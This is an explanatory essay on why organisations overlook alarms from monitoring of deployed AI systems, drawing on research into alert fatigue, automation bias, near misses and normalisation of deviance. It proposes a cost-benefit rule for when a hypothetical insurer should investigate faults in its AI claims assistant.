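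Researchers and software vendors have paid more attention to alerts than to who should answer them. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Fifteen reported trouble with thresholds or noisy alerts, and 19 described a tool or method that addressed part of that problem. Thirty reported unclear responsibility or missing skills, but only ten offered anything to address them.

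### Five possible explanations

People may respond less to alerts as they receive more of them, which is known as alert fatigue. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied how often clinicians accepted reminders from their medical records software. Each additional reminder during a visit made clinicians about 30% less likely to accept one, and they also accepted fewer when more were repeats. However, the researchers found no sign that clinicians tired of a newly introduced alert over time, so the clinicians may instead have learned which reminders were useless.

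That distinction affects the remedy, because a tired engineer needs fewer alerts, while an engineer who has learned that an alert is useless needs a better alert. For AI systems, the evidence for fatigue is mostly self-reports from practitioners. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, cites Leest and colleagues for the claim that repeated alerts nobody can act on reduce trust and lead some teams to ignore or disable their monitoring.

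**Trust in automated output.** Someone who trusts a system may be slow to believe that it has gone wrong. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested this trust by asking 27 radiologists to rate mammograms and showing them suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced also fell, from 82% to about 45%.

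This experiment used supposed AI advice, so it is closer to the insurer's situation than most of the research on warnings. But it measured whether doctors accepted a wrong answer, not whether they dismissed a warning about the tool itself. Excessive trust also can't explain every missed failure. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't judge how well a tool performs across a population. Even a sceptical doctor would have had trouble working out from a few patients that most of the Epic sepsis model's alerts were false.

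**People can mistake near misses for successes.** Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate the manager of a space mission. Some read that the mission had succeeded, some that it had failed, and some that it had escaped failure only by luck. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions, but the lucky manager got ratings similar to the successful one's and much better than the failed one's. In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who didn't.

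The insurer could easily make the same mistake. If the assistant overlooks a flood exclusion and an attentive handler happens to catch it, the team may record a correct decision and conclude that its checks work, even though the same draft might have gone out on a busier day.

Surviving a danger is some evidence that it was smaller than expected, so it can be reasonable to feel safer after a near miss, but Dillon and Tinsley concluded that this didn't account for the riskier choices. In later experiments with Cronin, they found that near misses made people more cautious when the story emphasised how close the disaster had come. None of these experiments involved monitoring an AI system.

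The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term **normalisation of deviance** in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the US space shuttle that broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had damaged the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. Because those flights returned safely, engineers and managers gradually began to treat some damage as an acceptable risk. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather could make the seals fail, but managers overruled them. Vaughan argued that people had largely followed their organisation's rules, and that the rules had come to allow something dangerous.

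A deployer can drift in the same way. Suppose handlers correct 12% of the assistant's drafts in March, 14% in June, 16% in September and 18% in December. If the insurer compares each figure only with the previous one, no single increase looks alarming, even though the correction rate has risen by half since March.

Vaughan based her explanation on a detailed study of one disaster, already knowing the outcome. Operators of every complex system accept some known flaws, usually without catastrophe, so a study that begins with an accident can't establish how often accepting a flaw leads to one. Applying her explanation to AI relies on a plausible analogy with spaceflight.

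People may discount a warning because believing it would cost them money. The strongest test of this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In a two-year field experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some plants. These auditors were paid from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited polluted less.

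The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the source of the auditors' pay. Pollution auditors also compare their measurements to a legal limit, while there is often no agreed limit on how many mistakes an AI assistant may make. For AI monitoring, NIST AI 800-4 reports participants' opinions about incentives, which are weaker evidence than an experiment.

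### When it is reasonable to ignore an alarm

Discounting a warning is often sensible, although most of these explanations treat it as a mistake. Most alarms about rare changes are false. In the earlier example, only about 14% of alarms were correct, so an engineer who dismissed every one would be right about six times out of seven.

However, the six false alarms would each have cost the engineer only some wasted effort, while the real one might have prevented serious losses. The insurer can allow for this difference by investigating when:

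p × L > C

Here p is the probability that the fault is real, L is the loss that the insurer can still avoid by finding the fault now, and C is the cost of investigating. Suppose a fault would cause ten wrong decisions a day, each costing $500 to correct, and would otherwise go unnoticed for 40 days. The avoidable loss is then $200,000. If the probability of a real fault is 14%, the expected saving is $28,000, so a $10,000 investigation is worth the cost even though 86% of such investigations would find no fault.

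The break-even probability is C divided by L, which is 5% in this example. The insurer should investigate any alarm that has more than a 5% chance of being right.

The result depends heavily on how much loss the insurer can still avoid. If handlers would notice the same fault within five days anyway, an investigation could save at most $25,000. The expected saving would be $3,500, so the insurer would do better to wait. Losses that have already happened don't count, although they may be a reason to look for affected customers.

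An investigation can range from rerunning a test for a few dollars to assigning an engineer to the problem for a week. It usually makes sense to start with a cheap second test. As in the earlier example, a second, independent alarm raises the probability of a real fault to about 72%. If the second test finds nothing, the probability falls to about 3%, which is below the break-even point. With these figures, testing again before deciding saves the insurer an average of about $2,900 per alarm, before subtracting the cost of the second test and any delay.

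For some alarms, the rule supports only a retest. If an alarm from an hourly check has a one in 550 chance of being right, a full investigation would save about $360 on average and cost $10,000. But if two more independent checks also raise alarms, the probability rises to about 32%, and a full investigation becomes worthwhile.

The formula assumes that an investigation will find the fault if there is one, which an outside auditor can't promise. If the investigation would find it only half the time, the expected saving in the first example falls from $28,000 to $14,000, still more than the cost. Below a 36% chance of finding it, the investigation would cost more than its expected saving. The formula also treats a 1% chance of losing $20 million as equal to a certain loss of $200,000. A company that couldn't survive the larger loss should investigate at a lower probability than the one the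 formula gives.

Commercial incentives can distort the calculation even when the arithmetic is correct. Suppose $150,000 of the $200,000 loss would fall on claimants whose claims the insurer wrongly refuses. If the insurer counts only its own $50,000, the expected saving is $7,000 and it won't investigate. A provider has a similar problem when it could find the fault cheaply in its own records but its customers would bear most of the loss. The insurer should therefore count the whole loss, including the claimants' share.

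### Turning the rule into practice

These probabilities are hard to estimate calmly while customers are complaining and the provider insists that everything is fine. When the insurer sets the alarm thresholds for its logs, it can also estimate the avoidable loss and the cost of investigating, and use these estimates to decide what each alarm should trigger. It might decide, for example, to rerun a fixed set of past claims if the correction rate stays above 15% for a week. To guard against normalisation of deviance, it should compare each month with the original baseline as well as with the previous month, and record who approved any change to the threshold and why.

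Each alarm also needs a named person who must answer it by a fixed time. The answer can be a decision not to investigate, but it should include the estimated probability and loss. Several bodies may conduct a better review than one, but each may assume that another is handling a particular alarm. In the 2024 hospital survey, 74% of hospitals held more than one body accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and about a quarter held four accountable. The named person should have enough authority to start an investigation, and a bonus that depends on the assistant's success would give them a reason not to.

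The insurer should add each alarm, and what any investigation found, to its list of complaints so that it can better estimate p for the next alarm. If one kind of alert produces 60 false alarms in a row, the insurer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such alerts are real. In the example above, a full investigation isn't worthwhile below 5%, so the insurer should improve the alert or retire it. It should count several alerts from the same failure as one, because otherwise one failure could make an alert look far more or less reliable than it is.

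Near misses belong on the same list, each with an estimate of what it would have cost if nobody had caught it. If a handler stops a wrongful refusal that would have cost $30,000, and would probably have missed it one time in three, the insurer can record an expected loss of $10,000 instead of a success.

Whether such rules work for AI monitoring is uncertain. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 included no formal evaluation and only nine included a test in live use. Deployers that adopt these rules should therefore check whether people follow them, perhaps by planting a known fault in a test copy and timing how long people take to respond to the alarm.

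Someone should also read ordinary outputs when no alarm has gone off. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a production system of AI agents whose operators spent 30 minutes a week looking at it as a user would, with no programming allowed. These sessions kept catching more silent failures than the automated checks. The result comes from one system, and the comparison favours the human observers because the researchers studied failures that tests had missed. The operators also tried a daily review by a language model. It found real problems, including an invented fact, but it also had two bugs and wrongly reported that an answer had been cut off.
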